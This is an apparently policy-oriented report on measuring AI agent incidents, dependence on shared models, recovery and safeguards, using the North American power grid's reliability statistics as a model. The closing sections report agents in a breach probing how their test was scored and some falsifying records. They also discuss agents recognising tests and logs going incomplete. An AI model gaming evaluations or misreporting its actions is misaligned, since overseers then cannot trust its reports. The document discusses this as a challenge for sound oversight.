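The report would need to say how much agents were used, which first requires deciding what counts as one agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an "agent instance" as the model and its supporting software running for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. This unit works well for tracing who did what, but less well for measuring activity, since one job may start a hundred short-lived instances. The report should also give agent-hours (the total time agents spend working) and the number of tasks they finish.

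Incidents would appear by level, using the scale from 0 to 5. Level 0 needs its own line because reporting it is voluntary.

To measure dependence on the same few models, the supervisor could use a formula that economists use for market concentration. It squares each model's share of agent-hours and adds up the results, so a score of 1 means that everyone uses the same model. If ten products each account for a tenth of agent-hours, the score calculated by product is only 0.10. But if seven of those products run on one model and three on another, the score calculated by model is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. The supervisor would therefore have to find out which model each product runs on, and then repeat the calculation for cloud providers and widely used tools.

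NERC measures restoration time until 95% of the equipment is working, and this measure would transfer fairly well to agents. The report should separately give the time until someone noticed the problem. For example, the warehouse failure lasted six months but might take an afternoon to correct. The report should also give the number of harmful actions that owners undid. Chan and colleagues call undoing an action a "rollback" and note that rollbacks help even if few companies adopt them.

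Like relays, safeguards can fail by letting through something they should stop or by stopping something harmless. Failures of the first kind are hard to count in ordinary use because those that cause no visible harm go unnoticed. The supervisor could plant test cases to measure them. If a purchasing system blocked 980 of 1,000 planted forbidden orders, its failure rate would be 2%. The report should also include false alarms, since Sidhu and colleagues warn that staff have to check large numbers of alerts.

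### How the denominator changes the trend

The Severity Risk Index showed that a single score can hide a lot, so this example combines only incidents into a score and keeps dependence, recovery and safeguards separate. An incident counts as 1 point at Level 1, 3 at Level 2, 10 at Level 3, 30 at Level 4 and 100 at Level 5. All the figures are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 incidents | 500 | 750 |
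| Level 2 incidents | 100 | 150 |
| Level 3 incidents | 17 | 24 |
| Level 4 incidents | 1 | 2 |
| Total points | 1,000 | 1,500 |

Total harm has risen by 50%. Whether agents have become more dangerous depends on what the supervisor divides by.

| Denominator | Year 1 | Year 2 | Points per unit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million agents | 2 | 6 | 500, then 250 | Down 50% |
| Billion agent-hours | 4 | 5 | 250, then 300 | Up 20% |
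| Billion finished tasks | 1 | 1.5 | 1,000, then 1,000 | None |

These figures would fit a year in which developers began to split each job among several short-lived agents. The number of agents tripled, but they completed only 50% more tasks. Agents also became faster, so agent-hours grew more slowly than the number of tasks completed. The incident rate halved per agent but rose by a fifth per agent-hour, so a developer could truthfully report an improvement and a critic a deterioration.

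Finished tasks are probably the best denominator, because they most closely reflect the benefit people get from agents. But tasks vary in size, and a company could lower its rate by dividing its work into smaller ones. The supervisor should choose the definitions before it sees the results, and publish the total and all three rates.

The weights matter less in this example. If each level counted ten times as much as the one below it, total points would rise by 58% instead of 50%. But about two-fifths of that rise would come from one additional Level 4 incident, which could easily be due to chance.

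### A forecast with people in reserve

NERC simulates future power shortages using long records of weather and equipment breakdowns. Nobody has comparable records for AI models, so a supervisor could not credibly estimate the probability that a model will fail. The supervisor could still examine what would happen if a model did fail, as NERC does in its seasonal scenarios.

| Scenario | What the supervisor would need to know |
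|---|---|
| A widely used model is suddenly unavailable | How much essential work stops, and who could take it over |
| An update makes agents work badly without stopping them | How soon people would notice, and whether owners could return to the old version |
| An attacker puts harmful instructions in a shared tool | Which agents use the tool, and how fast owners could disconnect them |
| Agents respond to one another and cause a shortage | Who can see the combined demand |

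The first scenario has already happened. Thomas reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the Department of Commerce imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The government later lifted the restrictions. A regulator may therefore cause the outage that a supervisor is preparing for, and would be wise to check the forecast before ordering a model off the market.

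Power systems keep generators in reserve. For agents, the equivalent is the people and alternative systems that could take over. By analogy with the reserve margin:

Takeover margin = (*T* − *W*) / *W*

*W* is how much essential work stops each day, and *T* is how much of that work people and other agents could do. Suppose hospitals in one region use agents for 10,000 urgent orders a day, and 6,000 of these depend on one model. The hospitals report that agents running on other models could handle 3,000 of the 6,000 and staff could handle 2,000. If the model disappeared, the margin would be (5,000 − 6,000) / 6,000, or about −17%. The backlog would grow by 1,000 orders a day and reach 5,000 after five days.

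If 2,000 of the 3,000 backup orders would go to a product that runs on the same model under another name, the margin falls to −50% and the backlog after five days is 15,000. Counting that product as separate backup is the same mistake as counting several gas plants on one pipeline as separate reserves.

Staff capacity is easy to overstate as well. Several hospitals may be counting on the same temporary workers, and people who haven't placed an order by hand for two years will be slow. A hospital could test its estimate by switching the agents off for a few hours on a quiet day. The takeover margin is also a poor measure for the second scenario, because people can't take over from agents that still appear to be working.

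### Where the comparison with the grid fails

Engineers can calculate how losing one power line will affect the others, but nobody can make the same calculation for agents, so the N-1 criterion applies to them only roughly. A company can check that it would cope without any one model, tool or supplier, but it can't show that the whole ecosystem would.

Owners can partly make up for this by setting their own limits, such as a cap on how many slots an agent may hold. Chan and colleagues also describe "agent channels" that keep agents' traffic to a website separate from other traffic. The website could then slow the agents down in an emergency without shutting out its human customers.

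The lack of a common unit like the megawatt is a less serious problem. NERC already classifies some events by what operators lost, such as control of their system, and a supervisor of agents can use several measures at once. It just wouldn't have a single threshold that anyone can check with a meter.

NERC also knows whom to call, because it registers the companies that own and run the grid, but an agent may have no known owner. Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to a person or company, as license plates link cars to drivers. The identity could stay private unless someone needed it for legal action. Without such links, one person could pose as thousands, which would make any count of agents unreliable. But identifiers are useful only if others recognise them, so a supervisor shouldn't wait for everyone to adopt them. It could start by registering organizations, as NERC does, with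 different duties for developers, cloud providers, operators of popular tools and the largest users.

Shared faults are a bigger problem for AI agents than for the grid because models are copied. The relays that spread the 2003 blackout had similar settings, but copies of a model start out identical, so one flaw could affect every owner on the same day. A developer can correct all the copies it hosts at once, but not those that other people have downloaded and perhaps altered. Alerts like NERC's would work well for downloaded copies, since the replies show how many owners have acted.

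Power plants last for decades, so five years of outage data describe much the same machines, but an agent's model may change several times in a year. Hassabis suggests updating the tests for frontier models about every quarter. Sidhu and colleagues write that statistical categories have to change with the technology, but that each revision makes it harder to compare one year with another.

NERC's lessons, alerts and cause codes could keep up with this pace, but a rule that takes eight years to write could not. Thomas would let minor changes, such as updated tests, take effect immediately, as they do at FINRA, where the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Rules about what owners must be able to do, such as stop their agents and hand over logs, should also last longer than rules about a particular model's settings.

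Borders are harder to deal with because agents can run on computers in any country, whereas anyone can see where power lines cross between the United States and Canada. Thomas would make US cloud providers and businesses responsible for the foreign models they offer or use, but he accepts that a determined individual could still access one.

Sharing warnings is more realistic than enforcing one set of rules everywhere. In a declaration that Canada signed in November, governments and AI companies promised "early warning systems" for serious incidents, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. The companies also agreed to shut systems down when necessary to prevent "cascading systemic risks", a phrase that describes the 2003 blackout fairly well. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*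 reports that the declaration isn't binding and that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed it.

The last difference, and the most troubling for anyone who wants to publish statistics, is that agents can adapt to a measure. An electrical transformer behaves the same whether or not an engineer is measuring it, so on the grid only the companies can adapt, for instance by calling a doubtful relay operation correct. Many agents in the Hugging Face breach tried to find out how their test was scored, and some falsified their records.

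If safeguards seemed to improve on planted tests, the agents might only have learned to recognise the tests. Hassabis wants the standards body to write tests that developers haven't seen. That would stop developers from training a model to pass them, but an agent could still notice that it was being tested. NERC's practice of checking one source against another would be more useful for supervising agents than it is on the grid. If a company's agents log 100 orders and its suppliers receive 120, the supervisor knows that the logs are incomplete, even if the agents or their owner say otherwise.
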